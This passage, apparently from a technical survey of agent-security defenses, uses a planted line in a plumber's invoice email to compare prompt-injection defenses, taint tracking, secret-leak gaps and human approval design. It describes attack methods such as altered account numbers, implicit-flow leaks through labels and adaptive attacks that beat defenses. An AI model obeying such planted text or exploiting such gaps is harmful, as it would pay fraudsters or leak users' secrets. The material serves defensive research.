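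- **Rewording.** A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note, rewritten in the style of an analyst. The final report contains the patient's diagnosis but no sentence from the page or the note.
- **Choice of tool.** A search result claims that a new compliance rule requires the agent to upload its findings to a certain address before doing anything else. The findings themselves are genuine, and the false rule appears nowhere in them. Its influence lies in the decision to upload.
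- **Memory.** An agent saves a confidential forecast in one session and uses it in a report in another, after the harness has discarded the first session's labels.

The choice of tool is the hardest to trace, because the tool's arguments may contain nothing that matches the untrusted data. Separating planning from reading normally keeps untrusted data from influencing that choice, but the planner can undo the separation by accident. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues report that in two attacked runs with CaMeL's rules off, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file requested. The planner never read the file, but the attacker who had altered it could still choose the tools. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked the attack.

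#### Looking for influence after the fact

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run. It works in three steps:

1. It builds a graph of the sources, tool calls and memory operations, in which saved items keep their labels, as they do in SPA.
2. For each consequential call, it compares the arguments with the sources that could have reached them. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for copied text, then for similar meaning. For a long document, it also compares one passage at a time.
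3. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

The last step is a counterfactual test. For the false compliance rule, NeuroTaint replaces the search result with a message that the search found nothing. If the agent would not have uploaded its findings in that case, the search result influenced the upload.

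Untrusted data influenced a consequential call in 200 of the 400 test scenarios, which came from 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 187 of these influences and raised 16 false alarms. It caught every case of copied text, 75 of 85 that required comparing meanings, and 37 of 40 in which the source affected only the decision. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory.

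NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios around the influences that NeuroTaint looks for, and their version of FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The original FIDES would mark the upload in the example as untrusted, along with many harmless calls, because it isn't designed to establish whether untrusted text made a difference.

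NeuroTaint can't stop a payment, because it works only after the run has ended. A harness could run similar tests before the payment, but it would rely on a model's guess about what another model would have done.

More importantly, evidence that data influenced an action doesn't establish whether the action is permitted. If NeuroTaint replaced the plumber's email with a neutral message, the agent would have no amount or account and wouldn't pay. This is true whether the invoice is genuine or altered, so the test finds influence in both cases. Removing only the lower part of the email could be more useful for examining the second payment. The agent would then pay the invoice once, which would show that the lower part caused the second payment.

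### Gaps in the guarantee

A system can track data correctly almost everywhere and still fail at one point. Garby and colleagues found two such gaps in CaMeL. Both concern secret data, but they show how easily a tracking system can lose a label.

Suppose a program may not reveal a bank balance to an outsider. CaMeL blocks a program that says "if the balance is over £10,000, send the outsider an email", because the decision to send depends on a secret. A longer program can get around this:

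```
rich  = True
check = True
if balance > 10000:  check = False
if check:            rich = False
if rich:             send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is over £10,000, the third line sets `check` to False and labels it secret. The condition on the fourth line is then false, so the program skips the instruction that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates labels only for instructions that run, so `rich` remains true and public, and the last line sends the email. If the balance is lower, `check` stays true, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is over £10,000 by whether the email arrives. Garby and colleagues credit the original example to J. S. Fenton, who published it in 1974.

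The second gap is in CaMeL's retry loop, which is outside the part that tracks labels. When a program fails, the loop prompts the model for another attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. One answer may be harmless, but the loop doesn't carry the label over to the next attempt, so further attempts can reveal more. If the secret is a balance below £65,536, sixteen answers would be enough to find it to the nearest pound.

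They also noticed a simpler mistake. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. A payment reference that includes the plumber's invoice number would therefore lose its untrusted label.

To steal secrets through these gaps, an attacker would first have to influence the program that CaMeL's planner writes. An ordinary email can't do this, because the planner writes the program before reading any email. But a guarantee should hold even when the planner makes a mistake or someone has compromised it.

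#### What LLMbda proves

To get such a guarantee, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A program has a conversation with the model that it can extend or clear, instead of variables that it can overwrite. The interpreter closes the first gap by stopping the program if a secret condition would determine whether it adds to a public conversation.

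For the second, they put the retry loop inside the language. Their agent, Randori, practises on a simulated bank until its plan works, and only then runs the plan on the real account. Errors during practice reveal nothing about the real balance, and a failed practice run can't pay the plumber twice.

They then proved a property called noninterference. Consider two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see. Because language models are random, each run has a range of possible visible outcomes. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of outcome $q$ in the two runs. The theorem says that a single set of probabilities $\omega(q)$, adding up to at most 1, satisfies

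$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

The probabilities for one run can add up to less than 1 because the program might never finish, or the interpreter might stop it. If $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the chances of this in the two runs, it follows that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}.$$

If both programs always finish, the right-hand side is zero, so the observer learns nothing about the secret. If one fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 30%, the visible outcomes can differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The secret can influence whether the program finishes, but nothing else that the observer can see.

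Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run, and the interpreter that actually calls the model. They have no comparable proof for real tools outside the language, because their test simulates the bank and its files inside the language.

The theorem also assumes that the initial labels are correct. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out how easily they can be wrong. A user may paste in text from a stranger, which the harness will then treat as the user's own words. The paper adds that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

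Finally, LLMbda lets a program endorse untrusted data, but the protection is then only partial. The proof ensures that endorsing a value can't cause a secret to leak. But a program can pay a fraudster without revealing a secret, so if the planner has endorsed the account number, the proof doesn't rule out the payment to the altered account.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a proof, which covers every attack that fits its assumptions, a benchmark covers only the attacks it contains. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe warn that researchers have mostly tested label-based and rule-based defenses on fixed sets of attacks. Similar tests had made earlier filters and training methods look strong. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks specifically for twelve of those earlier defenses, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

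LaunchSafe's own experiment gives some reason to expect better results from fixed rules outside the model. It tested Progent, which checks each call against rules about tools and arguments, on a small model and part of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to mislead the component that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This attack may have been weak, because disguising the harmful request also seems to have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

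Progent doesn't track where data came from, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels, and there is less evidence on those overall. *A2M* (2026) reports that optimised attacks on one model with a simplified version of FIDES succeeded 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks that would make an agent exceed the user's authority. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defense and in none with PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

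An attacker can get past a filter by making a message look harmless, but can get past fixed rules only if the policy allows the harmful action. The FIDES policy for AgentDojo payments, for example, ignores the labels of the arguments, so an attacker who knows this only has to put a different account number in the invoice.

### When the outside text is right

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to limiting outside influence because agents often need it. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That statement may well be true, and it isn't an instruction to the agent. A system that blocks all influence from the email will refuse the refund even if the approval is real.

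In many everyday tasks, untrusted data has to determine whether the agent acts. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem for defenses outside the model, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely.

The objection is strong against systems that discard outside claims, but a system can label a claim's origin without discarding the claim. The harness can use the label to identify claims that need support, then look for a person or record that can confirm them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention several ways to do this, including verifying the sender cryptographically, asking the user and checking external records.

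*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that data can influence a decision without justifying it. The email about the refund may properly lead the agent to look for an approval, but the approval in the finance system is what justifies paying. That approval has to match the traveller, the trip and the amount. Otherwise the sender could cite a genuine approval for someone else's trip.

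PACT provides this kind of support by letting a trusted procedure issue a certificate for an argument that fails its check. The certificate covers only that failed check and a particular role, and it limits how far the system may trust the value. The original source stays on record. Matching the plumber's account number against the saved payees could be such a procedure, and the rest of the email would remain untrusted.

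The certificate wouldn't stop the second payment, because the account really is the plumber's. Fan and colleagues say that PACT doesn't cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. The harness would also need to check what led to the call, or at least whether the agent had already paid the invoice.

Vouching also depends on somebody knowing the relevant facts. If the department head approved the refund in a conversation, the finance system may have no record of it, and the person using the assistant may not know either. The agent then has to ask the department head or leave the refund unpaid. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that each method of verification covers only some claims, so the size of the problem depends on which checks are available. If a firm records every approval, its agents face far fewer claims that they can't verify.

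## What set the action off, and who stands behind that instruction?

A line in the email set off the second payment, but the account is the plumber's own, so checking the account number can't stop it. A harness therefore has to track which instruction caused a call as well as where the call's values came from.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks along similar lines. In a control-flow attack, the attacker needs the agent to use a tool that the user's task doesn't require, such as a money transfer when the user asked for a summary of emails. In a data-flow attack, the attacker only changes the arguments of a tool that the agent would use anyway. Data-flow attacks are harder to stop, because taking unneeded tools away from the agent doesn't help. The altered account is a data-flow attack. The second payment doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it needs an extra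 action but no extra tool.

### Ranking instructions by source

One way to decide whose instructions count is to rank their sources. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text a tool returns. They trained a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The request for a second payment arrives through the mail tool, so it has the lowest rank and shouldn't trigger a payment by itself.

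Later training methods made models much harder to fool with known attacks. StruQ puts the user's prompt and outside data in separate channels, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. A study by He and colleagues tested both on a small model, Llama 3 8B, with AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. One kind of attack succeeded 17.1% of the time without a defense and never with either method. But the agent completed only 17.6% of ordinary tasks with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign, down from 35.3% without a defense. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, a successor called Meta SecAlign cut the same attack's success rate from 18.8% to 0.8%. Task completion rose from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because the training also taught the model to format its tool calls correctly.

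These figures are for fixed attacks. When He et al. used an automated search to adapt the planted text to the defense, with up to 200 attempts per case, the attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 15 of 61 cases. A model can also misjudge how much authority a text has. On Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, planted text disguised as a message from the user succeeded 33.0% of the time, compared with 1.5% for planted text containing an instruction to ignore previous instructions.

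Even a model that ranked every source correctly would have trouble when a user says "do what this document says". He and colleagues give the example "Complete the to-do list in this file". An agent that ignores instructions in files can't do the task, but if the user's request gives the file the user's own rank, anyone who can edit the file can add an item. He and colleagues exclude such requests from the attacks their defense has to stop.

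Most requests delegate less than that. In another of their examples, the user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize adding Carol. A rank can't express this limit because it applies to everything from a source, whereas the user has let the page determine only the choice between Alice and Bob.

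### Testing what caused the call

AttriGuard tests whether the user's request or the outside text produced a call. Unlike NeuroTaint, which replaced the outside text entirely, it keeps the facts in the text and weakens only the text's power to direct the agent. He and colleagues describe the following cycle for each step:

1. The agent reads the original text and proposes its next tool calls.
2. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
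3. The same agent receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten results. It proposes its next calls again, but nothing runs yet.
4. The harness runs an original call if the second attempt contains the same one. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the second attempt doesn't use that tool at all, the harness blocks the call and sends the agent a warning.

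The third step uses the agent's real earlier actions because two independent runs could diverge for harmless reasons. The rewritten text is used only for the comparison, since rewriting can damage details the agent needs. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8% of tasks when they worked from the rewritten text alone, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

The quantity that the test approximates is the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ at step $t$:

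$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the text could supply facts but not steer the agent. If the requested payment has a probability of 95% with the original email and 90% with the weakened one, its control effect is about 0.05. If the second payment's probability falls from 60% to 3%, its control effect is about 3. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard repeats the step once and checks whether the call reappears.

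The requested payment should reappear in the repeat, because the user asked for it and the rewritten email still contains the amount and the account. A second payment proposed later should disappear, because the agent's history shows that it has already paid. However, AttriGuard tells the agent to propose independent calls together, so it may propose both payments in one step. The published test accepts a call if it matches any call in the repeat, even one that has already been matched, so one payment in the repeat would clear two identical payments in the original. The harness could prevent this by counting each match only once. A payment to the altered account would still pass, because the rewritten email keeps the fraudster's number.

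#### Results and cost

AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to almost zero across four models and four fixed styles of attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 67.4% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, 57.6% without a defense, and 38.0% with CaMeL. On Llama 3.3 70B, it completed 54.3% with AttriGuard and 59.8% without a defense. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested AttriGuard on two other models and measured a larger drop in completed tasks, of 7 to 18 percentage points. Between 0.5% and 1.2% of attacks still succeeded in those tests.

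The repeated runs also take time. He and colleagues report that tasks under attack took an average of 32 seconds instead of 11 on Gemini, and 41 instead of 14 on Llama. In the rival's tests with GPT-4o-mini, AttriGuard added an average of 6.8 model calls per attacked AgentDojo task to the agent's own 4.2. On AgentDyn, it added 9.8 calls to the agent's 6.3.

The adaptive search beat AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. The best of the three other defenses tested on Gemini failed in 18. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a certain website. The planted text only had to mention that more information was available there, and an agent looking for information might reasonably follow the link. The test fails when the attacker's goal looks like a useful step in the user's task. If the user had told the assistant to "sort out whatever I owe the plumber",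 a plain statement that another £240 was due might be enough to cause the second payment.

### A cause is not a permission

AttriGuard, like NeuroTaint, looks for the cause of an action, which doesn't settle whether the action is authorised. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* separates the two with an example in which a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can only learn which file to send from a search result, and the same result might contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. Outside text helps to cause both emails, but the user authorised only the one to Alice. Choosing the file fills in a detail of the authority that the user gave, while adding a recipient expands that authority. In symbols,

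$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t).$$

The fact that tool result $O_i$ induced the call $c_t$ doesn't imply that the user's request $U$ permits it.

The paper's system, SARA, keeps separate records of what outside text urged the agent to do and what the agent has properly done:

1. A model turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects, operations and recipients, along with any values the user stated.
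2. A separate model reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal. It notes any tool call that the text urges, with the arguments. It would ignore an address in an email signature but note the same address in a request to forward a report there.
3. Once a tool result has urged an action, every later call with outside effects needs a review. The urging alone is no reason to refuse a call, since honest emails contain requests too.
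4. The reviewer allows a call only if it fits the contract, relies on objects found through earlier authorised steps, and has an acceptable source for every argument.

A value that first appeared in an action the agent was urged to take can't gain authority just because it turns up again in a later result. Otherwise an attacker could plant an address in an email and wait for the agent to find it again in an ordinary search.

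SARA is well suited to stopping the second payment, because its record shows that the agent has already paid the one invoice the contract covers. It may have more trouble with the payment the user requested. If an email says "please pay £240 to the account ending 7731", SARA notes the account number because the email urges a payment. The number then needs support from the user's request, which doesn't include it. The reviewer might accept that "the plumber's invoice" covers the account printed on it, or might refuse the payment. If the email listed the same details as plain facts, SARA might not note them at all, so the outcome could depend on how the plumber words the invoice.

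The following results are for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, and the completed tasks are those without an attack:

| Defense | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 72.5% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 40.9% | 0.1% | 25.3% |
| AttriGuard | 0.5% | 59.1% | 1.0% | 47.0% |
| SARA | 0.1% | 66.7% | 0.2% | 56.0% |

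SARA stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and preserved much more of the agent's work. It needed 2.4 extra model calls per attacked AgentDojo task, fewer than AttriGuard, but the calls were long, and the models processed 1.9 times as much text in total as an undefended agent. The attacks used four fixed wordings, so the results don't show how well SARA would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

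*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also reports tests of SARA with parts switched off. Without the record of urged actions, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.1% to 3.4%. In the tests of PACE, by contrast, tracking origins added almost nothing to a check on the user's authority. One likely reason for the difference is that SARA singles out values that somebody urged the agent to use, instead of treating all outside data as suspect. Without the record of authorised steps, SARA was no less secure, but the agent completed 53.5% of tasks under attack, down from 63.4%, because it could no longer justify details it had properly looked up, such as a file's identifier.

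### When agents instruct other agents

For larger jobs, a coordinating agent may split the work and give each part to a sub-agent with its own conversation. The coordinator's message then appears where a user's request normally would. If the planted line in the plumber's email has fooled the coordinator, the coordinator may tell a payment sub-agent to send £240 to the account ending 7731. That instruction started with the lowest rank, but in the sub-agent's conversation it looks like one from the user. AttriGuard would have no outside text to rewrite there, because the sub-agent hasn't read the email.

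Anthropic dealt with this problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. In a setting called auto mode, a reviewer, which is a separate model, approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the reviewer judges actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Inside a sub-agent, the coordinator's message counts as the user's, so any task that the coordinator assigns appears to be authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer at both ends of the hand-over:

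- **When the coordinator hands over a task**, the reviewer can still see what the real user wrote and that the task was the coordinator's own choice. It can refuse the hand-over.
- **When the sub-agent returns its results**, the reviewer examines everything the sub-agent did, because something it read may have hijacked it partway through. If the reviewer finds a problem, it adds a warning for the coordinator but still passes on the results.

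The warning can stop the coordinator from relying on bad results, but it can't recover money the sub-agent has already sent. The reviewer also checks the sub-agent's actions as they happen, but it compares them with the coordinator's message. The hand-over is therefore the best chance to catch a task the user never requested.

A vague task could still pass review. "Deal with the plumber's email" sounds close to what the user asked for, and once the sub-agent has that instruction, it appears to cover both payments. "Make one payment of £240 for this invoice" would leave less room for a second payment. Anthropic gives error rates for the reviewer in general but not for these two checks, so it isn't clear how often they catch such cases.

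### Credentials that carry the purpose

A message from another agent is only text, so the receiving agent can't verify who first asked for the task. A signed credential sent with the request could carry this information. Much of the work on such credentials happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for OAuth.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a short-lived token for requests that pass through several services within one organisation. If a bank used it for the invoice, the process might look like this:

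1. The assistant sends the payment request to the bank with an ordinary OAuth token.
2. The bank's front end exchanges that token for a transaction token from a central service. The new token contains the user's identity, the amount, the account and the purpose, and the central service signs it.
3. Each internal service, such as the fraud check or the ledger, verifies the signature before doing its part. If a compromised service changes the amount in the token, the next one can detect it.

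The token normally lasts for minutes at most. By August 2026 the OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft and planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December.

Two other proposals add information about chains of agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) has one field that names the user and another that names the agent that first received the user's authority. Both stay fixed, while a third field records the current agent and the number of hand-overs. *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (Barney, Pioli and Watson, 2026) adds a statement of purpose that no later agent may change, a ceiling on permissions and a limit on hand-overs. Software running alongside each agent adds a narrower purpose for the next step and signs the extended record. The receiving side then verifies every signature in the chain.

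CAAM is meant to prove that each request stays within what the user originally intended, but it only compares purposes using fixed rules, such as matching tags. A tag like "plumber payment" would fit the second payment as well as the first.

Both proposals are individual drafts that the IETF hasn't endorsed, and they expire in November and August 2026 respectively. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, stresses that discussion in the OAuth group doesn't make a proposal a standard. There are many competing proposals. In June, George Fletcher, one of the designers of transaction tokens, said the group had received too many AI drafts for one person to read (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). A related specification for carrying identity and authority between organisations had progressed further. By June, the steering group had approved it and it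 was awaiting publication (*OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status*, 2026).

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) argues that work between organisations needs a further guarantee that each hand-over can only narrow the authority, as in Zhu and Wang's rule for a single agent. Existing tokens often leave this to the issuer's policy, so an outside company can't check it from the token alone.

#### What a signature proves

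A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed these exact contents and that nobody has changed them since. A chain of signatures can show which agents took part and whether each stayed within the recorded limits. Neither proves by itself that the program presenting a token is its rightful holder. As Flanagan explains, anyone who holds one of the many OAuth tokens of this kind can use it, so a stolen token works for a thief unless the system also requires proof that the program has a secret key.

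A signature also can't prove that the signed contents were right. If the assistant copied the fraudster's account number before requesting the token, the signature protects that number from alteration. If the email led the assistant to believe that it owes a second payment, the assistant can request another token with the purpose "pay the plumber's invoice", and the new signature will be just as valid. To prevent this, the service that issues tokens would have to compare the request with what the user asked for and what the assistant has already paid before signing.

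Carrying the purpose with every request can also expose private information. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know that the agent may buy the ticket, but it doesn't need to know about the interview. A credential should therefore contain the limits that the receiving service has to check, such as one payment of up to £250 to the plumber, and leave out the rest of the conversation.

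## Is a person there to approve, and how long does an approval last?

Even with proof that the user set up the 3 a.m. payment, the harness would have to decide, without being able to ask anyone, whether an instruction from several weeks ago covers tonight's payment.

### What presence adds

When a person is at the screen, the harness can prompt them about a proposed payment. They may also notice a mistake that no prompt covered, and may be able to undo it in time.

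A user's presence doesn't by itself authorise an action. If the user asked only for a summary of their mail, the agent may not make a payment just because they are still at the desk. A job the user set up to pay the plumber remains authorised after they go to bed. Presence changes what the agent may do in only two ways. If the user said "check with me before you pay anyone", the agent needs an answer before it pays, which a sleeping user can't give. A user who is present can also grant new authority by saying yes.

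The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, makes a similar distinction. It is a specification for purchases by agents, and working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, are to continue its standardisation. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe two procedures:

- **Human present.** The agent assembles an order and the merchant signs the exact checkout. A trusted screen shows the details to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and so approves that checkout and that payment.
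- **Human not present.** The user approves a set of constraints in advance and leaves. The agent later signs the particular purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks it against the constraints.

If a constraint remains unresolved, the merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The user has authorised the payment in both procedures, but in the second the merchant can check only what the user thought to write down. To prevent double payments, AP2 also forbids the agent from creating overlapping permissions unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. But as written, this rule is an instruction to the agent, and in the second payment the email has misled the agent.

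Having the user present also reduces the harm from mistakes, because someone who spots a wrong payment within the hour can ask the bank to recall it. So a harness can reasonably allow a payment at 3 p.m. that it would hold back at 3 a.m., even if the user's authority for both is the same.

### Turns that nobody is watching

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out 30 design decisions, drawn mainly from building a desktop harness called Crewroom. One of them concerns unattended turns, where a turn is all the work from the message that starts it until the harness hands back control. Schedules, other agents, webhooks (automatic messages from other software) and the harness's own reminders can all start a turn when nobody is there, and a request for approval would then wait forever.

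Joshi compares four defaults for such turns. The last column applies them to the invoice.

| What an unattended turn may do | Main drawback | The 3 a.m. payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A web page with planted instructions can direct an agent that has full access | Runs, whatever the account |
| Project edits and read-only commands, with a refusal for anything that needs approval | The user has to write rules in advance | Runs only if a rule covers it |
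| Everything except commands that a checker flags | Planted instructions can still send files away | Runs unless the checker flags it |
| Work inside a sandbox that reaches only listed sites | Someone has to draw up the list | Runs, whatever the account, if the bank is listed |

For payments, the second of these options is best. The user could write a rule that allows one payment per invoice, up to £250, to the saved payee "Plumber". The harness can check that rule at any hour. A sandbox is more useful for a coding job, where restricting what the agent can reach limits most of the damage.

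Joshi argues that during an unattended turn, the system should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and state that nobody was there to approve it. If the model reads only "denied", it may try again or look for a way around the refusal.

The harness also has to track which turns are unattended. Under the simplest method, which marks the whole chat as attended once a person has typed in it, a scheduled job that runs at 3 a.m. would have the authority of a user who last typed in that chat at 6 p.m. Reminders, reports from background checks and messages that arrive when a usage limit resets could inherit that authority too. A scheduled prompt might even run a settings command that adds a permanent permission.

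Joshi therefore marks each turn separately. A turn counts as attended only if a message that started it carries the person's mark. Text from the software itself counts as coming from nobody, with a few exceptions such as resuming an interrupted turn. The rule rests mostly on reasoning, and Joshi labels it "Believed", not "Tested", although Crewroom met the matching item on the paper's checklist. A turn can also stay marked as attended after the person has gone, for example when a user starts two hours of work and leaves after ten minutes. If another agent's message arrives during an attended turn, it becomes part of that turn, which Joshi accepts because a task has to be able to read its helpers' replies.

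According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when Claude Code runs without an interface, it normally denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it. In auto mode, the reviewer decides instead. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total while a user is present, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Without an interface, reaching either limit ended the run in March 2026, but now Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

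With this change, a few mistaken blocks no longer ruin an overnight job, but the old rule also limited how many attempts a misled agent could make. An agent that keeps working can propose one variation after another, and each gives the reviewer another chance to approve something by mistake.

### How good is a yes?

Asking a person to approve an action helps only if their answer depends on what the action is. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

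A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

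The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no projects of their own to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People might be more careful with their own files, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, not from following one person through a session. Anthropic also published the study in support of its decision to make the automatic reviewer the default.

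Still, reports from real use suggest the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

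#### When to ask

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted, which is hard to do with a shell command. This suggests that agents should ask for approval less often, at points where the user has something to judge.

The 39% doesn't measure how many dangers users caught, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. After a rejection, Claude Code lets the user explain what to change. Plans also leave out details the agent hasn't found yet. "Find the invoice, read the amount and the account, and pay it" describes both the requested payment and the payment to the altered account. A user who approves that plan still needs to see the payment itself once the agent knows where the money would go.

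#### What to show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what a request for approval should contain in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

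Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
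| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For report.csv, the combined statement described the attachment as built from raw invoice rows and about to be sent by the agent to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the user's instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the statement's extra benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It also didn't help with violations that depended on several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

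Even with the shortest description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But they had only 12 decisions to make, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. The study shows how much a better display can help attentive people, but it doesn't show how well they would do after dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

The difference matters when deciding whether a question is worth asking. Let $q$ again be the probability that a payment is unauthorised and $K$ the loss that nobody could recover. Let $d$ be the chance that the user stops a bad payment when asked, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. If the user always approves good payments, asking is worthwhile when

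$$d\,q\,K > c.$$

With $q$ at 1% and $K$ at £240, asking someone as attentive as Anthropic's testers would save 33p on average, and asking someone as attentive as the volunteers who had the best display would save £1.82. For an invoice of £24,000, the savings would be about £33 and £182. Asking about every small payment is therefore hardly worthwhile, and if repeated questions make users less attentive, it also makes the question about the large payment less useful.

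### What a stored yes covers later

To reduce the number of permission requests, many harnesses let the user approve an action once and store the answer. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that learns permissions from past answers could therefore grant permissions based on approvals the user gave only because they were tired.

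A stored answer can also match actions that the user never considered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that four of them turn a yes into a reusable rule. They then measured how many later actions these rules would cover. For an action $a$ and the approvals $G_h$ that remain after $h$ ordinary tasks, they calculated

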